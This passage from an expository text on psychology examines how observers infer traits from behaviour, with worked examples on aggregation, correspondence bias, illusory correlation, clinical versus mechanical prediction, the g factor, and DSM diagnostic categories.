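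Interpreting behaviour will always require some charitable assumptions that no behaviour could overturn. Karl's colleague can find out whether Karl is shy, mistaken about coconut or making excuses, but only by assuming that he isn't someone who loves cake and is perfectly bad at getting it.

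## Consistency in observing behaviour

Suppose Karl's colleague tallies who refuses cake at work to learn who dislikes it. Karl might refuse once because he had a large lunch, so her tally will help only if he behaves in much the same way from week to week. She also has to apply the same rules to everyone. If she records a refusal when Karl leaves half his slice, but not when a friend of hers does, any difference between their tallies may come from how she counted.

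These requirements are easy to confuse, because a biased observer can make an erratic person's behaviour look regular. Someone who has already decided that Karl dislikes cake may remember the slices he refused and forget the ones he ate.

### How well one occasion predicts another

From the 1920s onwards, psychologists looked for broad traits, such as honesty or friendliness, by checking whether people who ranked high in one situation also ranked high in others. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that a person's behaviour in one situation predicted their behaviour in another only weakly, with correlations often around 0.2 or 0.3. If the correlation is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, someone who is friendlier than average in one situation has a 56 per cent chance of being friendlier than average in another, compared with 50 per cent if there were no connection.

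Mischel (2009) recalled that when tests failed to predict what people did, disappointed researchers blamed the tests or their own efforts, and nobody questioned the assumptions behind the tests. He met the same problem when he helped select the first volunteers for the Peace Corps, an American programme that sends people to work abroad.

Seymour Epstein replied that a single piece of behaviour is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait. He recommended aggregation, or averaging a person's behaviour over many occasions. Suppose lasting differences between people account for 20 per cent of the variation in how friendly they are on any one occasion, and passing influences such as mood and company account for the other 80. People's friendliness on any two occasions will then correlate at 0.20. If you average 20 occasions, the variation from lasting differences stays at 0.20, but the passing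 influences partly cancel out, and the variation they cause shrinks to a twentieth, from 0.80 to 0.04. Lasting differences now account for 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 83 per cent, of the variation between people's averages.

The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between single occasions, k is the number of occasions, and R is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.20 and k is 20, R is 4/4.8, or 0.83, so an average of 20 occasions should correlate at 0.83 with an average of another 20.

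This is a big improvement, but it does not make single occasions much easier to predict.

| Occasions averaged | Correlation with an equally long average | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The figures in the last column can't rise above 0.45, the square root of 0.20, however many occasions you average. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right, since a long record may predict who will eat the most cake next year and still be a poor guide to whether Karl will take a slice on Friday.

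The formula also assumes that passing influences on one occasion are unrelated to those on the next. If all 20 occasions fall in the same bad week, the average will partly reflect that week. Shryock, Condon and Weston, in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, note that it is unclear how far people's average emotions reflect lasting differences rather than temporary states. Epstein himself warned that averaging the wrong things can lose information and even make a measure less reliable.

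### Patterns of the form "if this, then that"

Averaging a person's behaviour across situations treats the variation between them as noise. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compared this to meteorologists studying only climate averages. They would learn that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but they would never understand why the weather changes.

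Their main evidence came from a study that Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published in 1994. Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers first asked children and staff to describe people at the camp. These descriptions often included conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers used these conditions to choose five situations to record: another child teasing or threatening the child, an adult warning the child, an adult punishing the child with time out, another child making a friendly approach, and an adult giving praise.

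Most children are more aggressive when somebody teases them than when somebody praises them, so the researchers scored each child against the average for that situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children after an adult's warning, and less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not especially so after a warning. The researchers compared each child's pattern in one half of the records with the pattern in the other half, which should be unrelated if these differences from the average were noise. Across all the children, the two halves correlated at 0.47 on average for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk.

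These figures are modest. When the researchers ran a stricter test that compared only the three unpleasant situations, the patterns for verbal aggression and compliance were just as stable, but the correlations for whining and helpful talk were no longer statistically significant. The study still shows that at least some of what averaging discards is a lasting feature of the child. For example, if one child scores +2 for aggression after warnings and 0 when others are friendly, and a second child scores the reverse, both average +1 and would seem equally aggressive to anyone who saw only the averages.

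An overall total can also hide a change. Suppose other children tease a boy ten times a week and he hits back three times. A month later they tease him only five times a week, but he still hits back three times. His total is the same, but he now hits back 60% of the times he is teased, up from 30%. Wright and colleagues separated children's experiences from their reactions in this way, and found that children with opposite patterns of change could show similar amounts of overall change.

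If-then patterns may also explain why people feel more consistent than Mischel's correlations suggest. In an earlier study, researchers repeatedly observed 63 students at Carleton College in situations that called for conscientiousness, such as classes and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent than others from one situation to the next. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the records, they found that these students' if-then patterns were stable, with an average correlation of nearly 0.5, while the others' patterns had almost no stability. The students may have been right about themselves, if by "consistent" they meant that they behaved the same way each time a particular situation recurred.

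Mischel and Shoda explained such patterns by proposing that each person has a stable system of expectations, feelings, goals and ways of interpreting events, and that different situations activate different parts of it. Several accounts of what happens inside a person fit the same record of behaviour. Child 9 may have felt humiliated by warnings, or may have learned that shouting made adults give up. An investigator can narrow down the explanations by using an if-then pattern, but not an average, to choose which situation to vary next.

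### Taking behaviour at face value

The camp researchers could find these patterns because they recorded the situation along with the behaviour. Everyday observers often fail to allow for the situation, even when they know about it.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short exam answer that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, and asked them to estimate what its writer really thought. Some students read that the writer had been free to take either side, while others read that the exam question had required the side they took. Estimates could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

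| | Essay defends Castro | Essay criticises Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

An assigned essay gives no evidence about its writer's opinion if anybody would follow the instruction, whatever they believed. Yet the difference in the second row is still half as large as in the first. The students made some allowance for the instruction, but apparently too little. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to infer an attitude or trait that matches someone's behaviour even when the situation is enough to explain it.

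Jones and Harris found this tendency while testing a different prediction, that the writer's freedom would matter mainly when the essay took the unpopular side. That prediction failed in this experiment. They worried that some readers had overlooked the instructions or not believed them, so they ran two more experiments with different cover stories. In one, they made some readers write an essay on an assigned side before judging anyone else's. The tendency appeared in all three experiments.

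Correspondence bias has also been replicated in a much larger study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated tests of 28 psychological findings, and only 15 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Correspondence bias was one of them, with a very large effect. In that replication, 7,197 people read an essay for or against the death penalty and learned that its writer had been assigned that side. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), they rated the writer's own view at 10.98 on average when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against.

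The difference was greater among people who found the essay persuasive, which suggests a partial defence of these readers. People probably argue better for what they believe, so a persuasive essay might be some evidence of sincerity. But the readers couldn't have known how well the same writer would argue for the other side, and the essay's persuasiveness hardly justifies a gap of six and a half points.

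### Seeing connections that are not there

Observers also make mistakes when they judge whether two things go together. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes a 1967 study by Loren and Jean Chapman of a test in which clinicians interpret a patient's drawing of a person. The Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. Of the clinicians, 91 per cent thought that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82 per cent thought that a large head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such connections.

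The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with statements about the symptoms of the person who supposedly drew it. They had arranged the statements so that no symptom was related to any feature of the drawings. The students still reported the same connections as the clinicians, although they had no clinical experience to mislead them. Presumably both groups relied on what the words suggest, since we associate eyes with watching and heads with brains.

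It is easy to see how experience could seem to confirm such a belief. Imagine 100 patients.

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Drew unusual eyes | 36 | 24 |
| Drew ordinary eyes | 24 | 16 |

Exactly 60 per cent of the patients in each row are suspicious, so how a patient draws eyes doesn't help predict whether they are suspicious. But a clinician can remember 36 suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes, and that feels like a lot of evidence. Watts and colleagues report that people generally pay too much attention to the top left cell. You have to compare all four cells to see that there is no connection.

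Training may not stop people from seeing connections that don't exist. In 1976 John Dowling and John Graham ran a similar experiment with a widely used personality questionnaire. They paired the names of its scales with ten descriptions of behaviour, again with no real connection between them. Undergraduates reported a connection for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire did so for nine.

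King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, replicated the effect with handwriting. They gave 78 students a book of 40 handwriting samples, each beside an invented personality profile that had been paired with it at random. The students had 15 minutes to look for connections. Half of them got a version with every personality score reversed, so that a modest writer became an egotistical one. The two groups' judgements still correlated at 0.83, although they should have disagreed, or reported nothing, if the students had relied on the profiles. Both groups tended to associate large handwriting with egotism and fast handwriting with impulsiveness, as graphologists do.

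King and Koehler had asked other students to rate how similar in meaning words such as "fast" and "impulsive" were. These ratings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the judgements. In a second experiment, they built nearly perfect correlations into the book, some of them the opposite of what graphologists claim. The judgements still leaned towards the graphologists' claims after allowing for the actual correlations.

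People who share an illusion will agree with each other. King and Koehler cite a review in which graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated at 0.42 on average, and untrained people's at 0.30. But handwriting correlated with personality at only 0.12, and some of the studies behind even that figure were flawed.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) showed that people's agreement with their personality test results can be weak evidence that the test works. Forer gave 39 of his psychology students a test about their interests and ambitions, and a week later handed each of them an identical typed personality sketch with their own name on it. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave average ratings of 4.26 for the sketch's accuracy and 4.31 for how well the test revealed personality.

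All the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the thirteen statements from an astrology book he found at a news-stand. The average student accepted about ten of them. Of the 39 students, 38 marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

The students were probably right to accept most of these statements, since people do criticise themselves and doubt their decisions. Their mistake was to credit the test. A statement that nearly everyone accepts can't help to tell one person from another, just as the question about walks couldn't when 80 per cent of each group agreed with it. Forer also found no significant relation between students' opinions of the test and how many statements they had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a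 4.

Teachers have repeated this demonstration ever since. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online. 85 per cent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 per cent were willing to use it as future psychologists. Wegbreit (2025) reports in *Time to Write Off Handwriting Analysis of Personality* that a fake profile based on handwriting also fooled students.

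Such feedback is more informative if each person is shown two unlabelled descriptions, their own and a stranger's, and asked to pick their own. If the descriptions fit everyone equally well, people will pick correctly about half the time.

### Fixed rules and expert judgement

People weigh evidence about each other badly, so it might be better to let them do less of it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. Grove and Meehl (1996) define them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks about the information, perhaps discusses it with others, and reaches a judgement. The mechanical method uses an equation or a table instead. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as who would succeed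 in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the mechanical method did at least as well as the experts.

Later reviews have supported him. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the two methods did about equally well in most of the rest. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) also found a moderate advantage for formulas in predictions by mental health practitioners. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger advantage in decisions about jobs and university places. They noted that people are better at collecting information than at combining it, so an interviewer might do best to rate each answer and let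 a formula calculate the total.

The equations can be simple. In a 1979 article, Robyn Dawes described a study in which students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas that imitated how each student judge weighed the information reached 0.50. Each formula's weights came only from the judge it imitated, so the improvement must have come mainly from applying them the same way every time. A formula that gave all ten pieces equal weight reached 0.60.

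This is the best evidence for using crude tools consistently, and it supports the placeholder argument's claim that a crude measure can be better than none. Someone could reasonably cite it in favour of a crude personality test. But it concerns predictions, and another of Dawes's results shows why it doesn't extend to mental processes. He also tried formulas with random weights, constrained only so that each piece of information counted in the right direction. These averaged 0.51, well ahead of the judges, even though random weights don't describe how students earn their grades.

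Very different formulas can succeed because their results are nearly the same. Suppose that applicants' school grades and test scores correlate at 0.5. One university adds the two together, and another counts grades twice. If both measures are on the same scale, the universities' totals will correlate at:

4.5 / √(3 × 7) = 0.98

Both will therefore admit almost the same people and predict their success about equally well, even if grades really matter twice as much as test scores, or half as much. This is a case of underdetermination, which is welcome in practice because the universities don't need to know the right weights.

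Dawes gave an even simpler formula for happiness in marriage, which was how often a couple made love minus how often they argued. In one study of 42 couples, all 12 of the unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy ones did. The formula works well without explaining why the unhappy couples argue. Meehl (1990) made the same distinction between prediction and explanation. He criticised how psychologists test explanatory theories, but said that most of his criticisms did not apply to purely practical generalisations, such as whether a certain response to an inkblot predicts suicide.

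There is another reason why the success of formulas is of little help in identifying a mental process. Researchers could compare these formulas with experts only because they eventually learned the students' grades, or which prisoners broke parole. Nobody has a record like that for the two walkers, which is the coordination problem again. A formula would label them consistently, but the labels could still be wrong, just as a graphologist can measure handwriting consistently with a ruler and still misjudge the writer.

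No one should follow a formula blindly. Meehl gave the example of a man who nearly always goes to the cinema on a certain night of the week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. But experts who may overrule a formula whenever they like tend to see too many cases as exceptions.

### Rules for a careful observer

The colleague should write down what counts as a refusal before she starts. She might count turning down an offered slice as a refusal and a half-eaten slice as an acceptance, no matter who leaves it. She should also note the situation each time, including who made the offer and who was watching. If the manager has just asked everyone to leave the cake for visitors, Karl's refusal is almost no evidence of his tastes, and she should keep it separate from the others.

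It would be better still if the person who records the refusals didn't know what she expected to find. In the drawing test, for example, one person could judge the eyes without seeing the diagnosis, and another could make the diagnosis without seeing the drawing. Somebody should then calculate the connection from all four cells of the table, because even an observer with no stake in the answer may see a connection that the words suggest, as King and Koehler's students did.

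A second observer can reveal whether the rules are clear enough, but the plain percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two people each record 90 of 100 offers of cake as refusals. Even if they did so at random, they would agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

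This figure is called Cohen's kappa. It is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A low kappa is a reason to rewrite the rules. A high one shows that the observers are seeing the same thing, though they may all be misinterpreting it in the same way, as the graphologists did.

Finally, the colleague should write down her predictions before she looks, and ask anyone who disagrees to do the same. If she thinks Karl dislikes cake, she might predict that he will refuse at least eight of the next ten slices at work and at least eight of the next ten at home. Someone who thinks he is shy might predict at least eight refusals at work but no more than three at home. If Karl then refuses nine at work and two at home, her prediction was wrong, and they have found an if-then pattern. They would still need to find out whether he refuses at work because people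 are watching or because the office cake is worse.

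## Mistaking the behavioural category for the real process

Suppose Karl turns down nine slices of cake in ten, so his coworkers call him an abstainer. When he turns down another slice and a newcomer asks why, someone answers, "Because he's an abstainer." That explains no more than "it expects food" did for Skinner's rat, because the only evidence that Karl is an abstainer is that he refuses cake.

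This mistake is called reification, or treating a convenient label or statistical summary as a thing that exists and causes behaviour. Psychoanalysts did it when they described libido as flowing. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) warns researchers against a similar fallacy, thinking they have explained an effect by naming it. Uher argues that many psychologists mistake their descriptions of a phenomenon for the phenomenon itself.

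The mistake is easy to see in Karl's case. It is harder to see when the label comes out of a calculation.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) calls this one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. Spearman explained it by proposing that a single general ability, g, contributes to every test. Psychologists estimate g by factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that would account for the correlations between tests. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in intelligence tests. It also predicts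 school achievement, job performance and how long people live.

Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that such correlations do not establish that a general ability exists. For example, suppose there are six unrelated abilities and four tests that each add up three of them.

| Test | Abilities it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1, 2, 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1, 4, 5 |
| Puzzles | 2, 4, 6 |
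| Memory | 3, 5, 6 |

Any two of these tests share exactly one ability. If the abilities vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

1 / √(3 × 3) = 0.33

Someone who does well at vocabulary will therefore tend to do well at the other three tests, although no ability contributes to more than two of them.

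Now suppose Spearman is right, and each score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to that test, which has twice the variance. Every pair of tests will then correlate at 1/(1 + 2), which is also 0.33. The two tables of correlations are identical, so factor analysis will find one general factor in both, even though in the first case the factor only summarises how the tests overlap.

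Thomson used dice instead of abilities. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up a set of dice, and let some dice count towards several tests. Of the 145 dice for each imaginary pupil, 109 counted towards only one test and none counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for a class of 36. Spearman had devised a criterion that should come to about 1 if a general factor is present, and for the dice it averaged 1.04. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils even to begin telling his correlations apart from a set with a real general factor. He argued that Spearman's calculations could not settle whether general ability existed, and he warned readers not to conclude that it was a fiction.

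One can object that the dice, like the six abilities, were carefully arranged to give this result. In later work Thomson did without the arrangement. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses 40 per cent of the bonds and another uses 90 per cent, they should share about 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9). Their correlation should be:

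0.36 / √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6

In general the correlation is √p₁ × √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions that the two tests use. A single general factor produces the same pattern, in which each test has one number and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, replies that this version assumes the general ability it was supposed to do without. A bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the proportion of bonds a test uses is its relationship to g under another name. On this argument, Thomson has reified thousands of little g's instead of one big one. Tredoux also asks how a mind would divide a hard problem among independent bonds and put the results back together.

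That is a good objection to the bonds as a theory of intelligence. It doesn't apply to the six abilities, since none of them helps with more than half the tests, but they are contrived. Thomson apparently couldn't give an example that both lacked a general ability and needed no special arrangement. The contrived example is still enough to criticise Spearman's inference.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) reports other objections, based on evidence, from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although they ought to draw on few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem to need much the same abilities, yet they often correlate only modestly. But the same review also criticises g, because a century of research has produced no agreement about where it comes from, and because it explains differences between people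 without giving any clue to how the mind is organised. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concluded that the bonds and g explanations are statistically indistinguishable, although they interpret the workings of the brain in radically different ways.

### Abilities that help one another

Another way to get a general factor without a general ability is for abilities to help one another develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) and called it mutualism. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words.

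Here is a simplified version with two abilities. Each child has a natural level of reasoning, a, and a natural level of vocabulary, b, and these are unrelated. Each ability also gains a fifth of the level that the other reaches:

R = a + 0.2V and V = b + 0.2R

Solving these gives R = (a + 0.2b)/0.96 and V = (b + 0.2a)/0.96. Both abilities now depend on both natural levels, so they are correlated. If a and b vary equally, the correlation is:

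(2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.38

Mutualism makes predictions about how people change, which correlations from a single day can't test. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started out better at either vocabulary or reasoning improved more at the other. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a theory based on g, but the study covers only two abilities, and something else, such as a good school, might have helped people with both.

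Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is right, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in genes or the brain is useless. Thomson once compared factors to an index of the cost of living. Such an index can be very useful and may predict wage claims, but it doesn't make bread more expensive, because the price of bread is one of the things it summarises.

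Researchers have looked for g in genes anyway. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) describes a genetic g, which summarises the genetic influences shared by seven cognitive traits. It was related to 15 of 20 other traits. For five traits, including educational attainment and lifespan, genetic g did not seem to account for the whole connection. Those who believe g is a real cause can reasonably cite such findings, but mutualism also predicts shared genetic influences, because a gene that improved vocabulary would indirectly improve reasoning.

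The dispute affects how people should understand the benefits of school. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) reports that the evidence doesn't support a direct effect of education on g. If g is a cause, education apparently improves particular skills but not general ability, whereas if g only summarises those skills, there is no separate general ability for education to improve.

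An experimenter could learn more by changing an ability than by calculating more correlations. If the six abilities in the table were real, training ability 1 would improve vocabulary and arithmetic but not puzzles or memory. If there were a true general ability, raising it would improve all four at once. Under mutualism, training vocabulary would improve reasoning too, but only gradually.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

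Even if a factor causes differences between people, it might not describe anything that goes on inside any one person. The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued this in a 2003 article on the theoretical status of hidden variables.

A psychologist who surveys a thousand people once can find out whether the more extraverted ones go to more parties, but not whether extraversion makes one of them, Karl, go to parties. That depends on how Karl would behave if his own extraversion changed. The survey can't show this, because its results could be the same whether everybody changes in the same way, different people change in different ways, or nobody's extraversion ever changes. Borsboom and his co-authors accepted that a hidden variable can cause differences between people, but they held that anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a process within a person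 has to put that process into the model and collect data on it.

The two kinds of pattern can even run in opposite directions. Here are three imaginary typists, each on an unhurried day and a hurried one.

| | Words per minute, unhurried | Errors per 100 words | Words per minute, hurried | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Ben | 60 | 4 | 70 | 6 |
| Cara | 80 | 2 | 90 | 4 |

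Faster typists make fewer errors because they have had more practice. But each of the three typists makes more errors when typing faster. So although the correlation across typists is real, advising Ann to type faster would lead her to make more errors.

A process is ergodic if the pattern across many people at one time matches the pattern in one person over a long time. In 2018 Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus compared the two in six sets of data, each with about as many measurements per person as there were people (87 to 94). The averages for groups and individuals agreed fairly well, but the variation around those averages was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups, so anyone using group figures to predict an individual would be much too confident. Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied, correctly, that group results can still apply to individuals when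 a process isn't strictly ergodic, but researchers have to check whether they do.

In a study published in 1998, Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf asked 22 people to describe themselves every day for 90 days, using adjectives from the Big Five. When they averaged the results across everyone, the adjectives that rose and fell together were roughly those that belong to the same trait, but this was not true for many of the individuals. The Big Five could therefore describe very well how people differ without corresponding to five mechanisms inside each person.

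Maxwell's work on colour avoided this problem because each of his observers made the whole series of matches, so his equations described one person's colour vision. Similarly, a psychologist who wants to know how the second walker answers questions would need to question that walker many times under different conditions, not just correlate the answers of a thousand walkers.

### Two measures with the same name

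Psychologists measure self-control in at least two ways. They ask people whether they are good at resisting temptation, and they give them tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour. People answer more slowly when the word and the colour don't match, and psychologists often take a small delay as a sign of good control.

If tasks of this kind and people's descriptions of themselves both measure self-control, people who score high on one should score high on the other. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern combined results from 282 samples, with more than 33,000 people, and found that the two correlated at only about 0.10.

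Part of the trouble is that the tasks don't distinguish well between people. In 2018 Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner gave people seven well-known tasks and repeated them three weeks later. Reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most of the tasks. The researchers called this the reliability paradox, because the tasks are popular for producing their effects so dependably. Nearly every laboratory that runs the Stroop test, for example, finds the delay.

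The paradox disappears once we distinguish an effect that nearly everybody shows from one that varies between people. Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 50 milliseconds on average, and random error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. On the first task, people's true delays have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, so lasting differences account for only 10²/(10² + 20²) of the variation in scores, a reliability of 0.20. On the second, true delays have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, so the reliability is 40²/(40² + 20²), or 0.80. If scores are normally distributed, about 99 per cent of people would show a delay on the first task and 87 per cent on the second. An experimenter who wants a dependable effect will choose the first task, even though its scores are nearly useless for comparing individuals.

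Unreliable measures also correlate less than the things they measure. If a task has a reliability of 0.4 and a questionnaire 0.8, a correlation of 0.10 between them implies an underlying correlation of:

0.10 / √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18

That is still very weak, so unreliability is only part of the explanation. Ignoring a word for a second, as the Stroop test requires, is probably a different skill from leaving a packet of biscuits in the cupboard for a week. *Questioning Psychological Constructs* suggests that constructs are usually composites, and that each measure covers only part of one. On this view, we should expect two measures of self-control to give different results, and their shared name does harm only if someone relies on it to infer from a Stroop score how well a person resists biscuits.

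Some researchers reply that the problem is how the tasks are usually scored. Psychologists normally average each person's response times in each condition and subtract one average from the other, which discards information about how much the times varied. Kvam (2024), in *Revisiting the role operational definitions in psychological science*, recommends modelling how a construct produces behaviour on a particular task, and estimating each person's value on the construct together with the measurement error. He argues that constructs defined this way are more reliable and valid than ones defined by a fixed procedure. In a 2025 tutorial, Nathaniel Haines, Kvam and their colleagues applied such models to several tasks, including the Stroop test, and people's results were more consistent from one session to the next than when the usual averages were used.

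This is real progress, and the low figures from 2018 are not a good reason to dismiss the tasks. But researchers can use a model to show that people's true delays are stable and still not know exactly what Karl's delay is. In 2023 Jeffrey Rouder and his colleagues found that many studies of such tasks have so much trial-to-trial noise that even a good model leaves the correlation between two tasks very uncertain. And even a perfectly reliable Stroop score might be only weakly related to how someone behaves around biscuits.

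### How psychiatry came to rely on lists of symptoms

Psychiatrists have used placeholders for decades because they have almost no laboratory tests for mental disorders. Most American psychiatrists diagnose patients using the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM).

The first two editions of the DSM gave little guidance on how to make a diagnosis. As a result, schizophrenia seemed to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain in the 1970s, because American psychiatrists also gave the diagnosis to people who had been ill for only a short time (Hyman, 2010, *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*). By then a wrong diagnosis could keep a patient from a treatment that worked, since lithium helps people with bipolar disorder but not people with schizophrenia.

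In 1980, the third edition replaced loose descriptions with lists of criteria that clinicians could observe or ask about. For example, a diagnosis of schizophrenia required at least six months of illness. The difference between the two countries then disappeared. The manual mostly left out the causes of disorders. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) explains that psychiatrists had several conflicting theories about causes and little evidence to choose between them. Using operational definitions was sensible in the circumstances, and Hyman agrees that there was no reasonable alternative to relying on symptoms.

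The criteria made psychiatrists agree partly by setting arbitrary cutoffs. Hyman knows of no evidence for choosing six months, and the World Health Organization's classification requires only one month. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the 1980 edition, said that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". Two patients with five symptoms each may have only one in common (5 + 5 − 9 = 1). The symptoms must include low mood or loss of interest, which leaves 227 qualifying combinations. A researcher who compares "people with depression" with everyone else could be averaging over several conditions.

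### Hyman's warning

Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main American funder of psychiatric research, from 1996 to 2001. He says that most researchers understood, at least outside their own projects, that the DSM categories were provisional. This made little difference, because grant reviewers and journals nearly always required them to use DSM criteria. Even researchers who worked with mice had to show that the animals' condition resembled a DSM disorder. Hyman called the result "an unintended epistemic prison".

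One of his examples concerns drugs for schizophrenia. Existing drugs reduced hallucinations and delusions, but many patients remained disabled by problems with memory and self-control, which the drugs barely helped. The DSM criteria didn't mention these problems. The US Food and Drug Administration took the criteria to represent expert agreement, so it held that it could not, on its own, recognise the problems as a target for new drugs. This changed only after a series of special meetings between government, universities and drug companies.

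Hyman was also baffled to find that NIMH had paid for genetic studies that collected only enough information to give each person a diagnosis. If the categories were wrong, nobody could have used those data to find better ones.

He didn't think the categories were inventions. Psychiatrists have described similar groups of symptoms in different centuries and cultures, and the disorders run in families. About 1 per cent of people have schizophrenia, compared with about 9 per cent of the brothers and sisters of someone who has it. But a category can pick out something real and still have the wrong boundaries, and the evidence doesn't support the boundaries of these categories. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism share some of their genetic risks, and there is no obvious gap between people who have depression and people who don't.

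### The search for something better

NIMH responded with the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC. Researchers who use it start with a basic function, such as responding to threats, and study that function in people with different diagnoses, using measures that range from genes to questionnaires. Bruce Cuthbert, who led RDoC, said it was not a replacement for the DSM, though people often describe it as one. In *RDoC in future classification*, he writes that NIMH did not begin the project as a trial run for a new classification, and he told Scientific American that the DSM was too important to discard. He hoped RDoC would supply biological information for later editions.

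In April 2013, shortly before the fifth edition of the DSM appeared, Thomas Insel, then the director of NIMH, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. A few days later Kupfer, the chair of the DSM-5 task force, said in *Chair of DSM-5 Task Force Discusses Future of Mental Health Research* (2013) that psychiatrists had been promising patients biomarkers for decades, meaning measurable biological signs of a condition, such as a protein in the blood. "We're still waiting," he added.

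Psychiatrists are still mostly waiting for biomarkers. In Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a former member of the committee planning the next edition of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, writes that no psychiatric condition except Alzheimer's disease has a scientifically valid biomarker.

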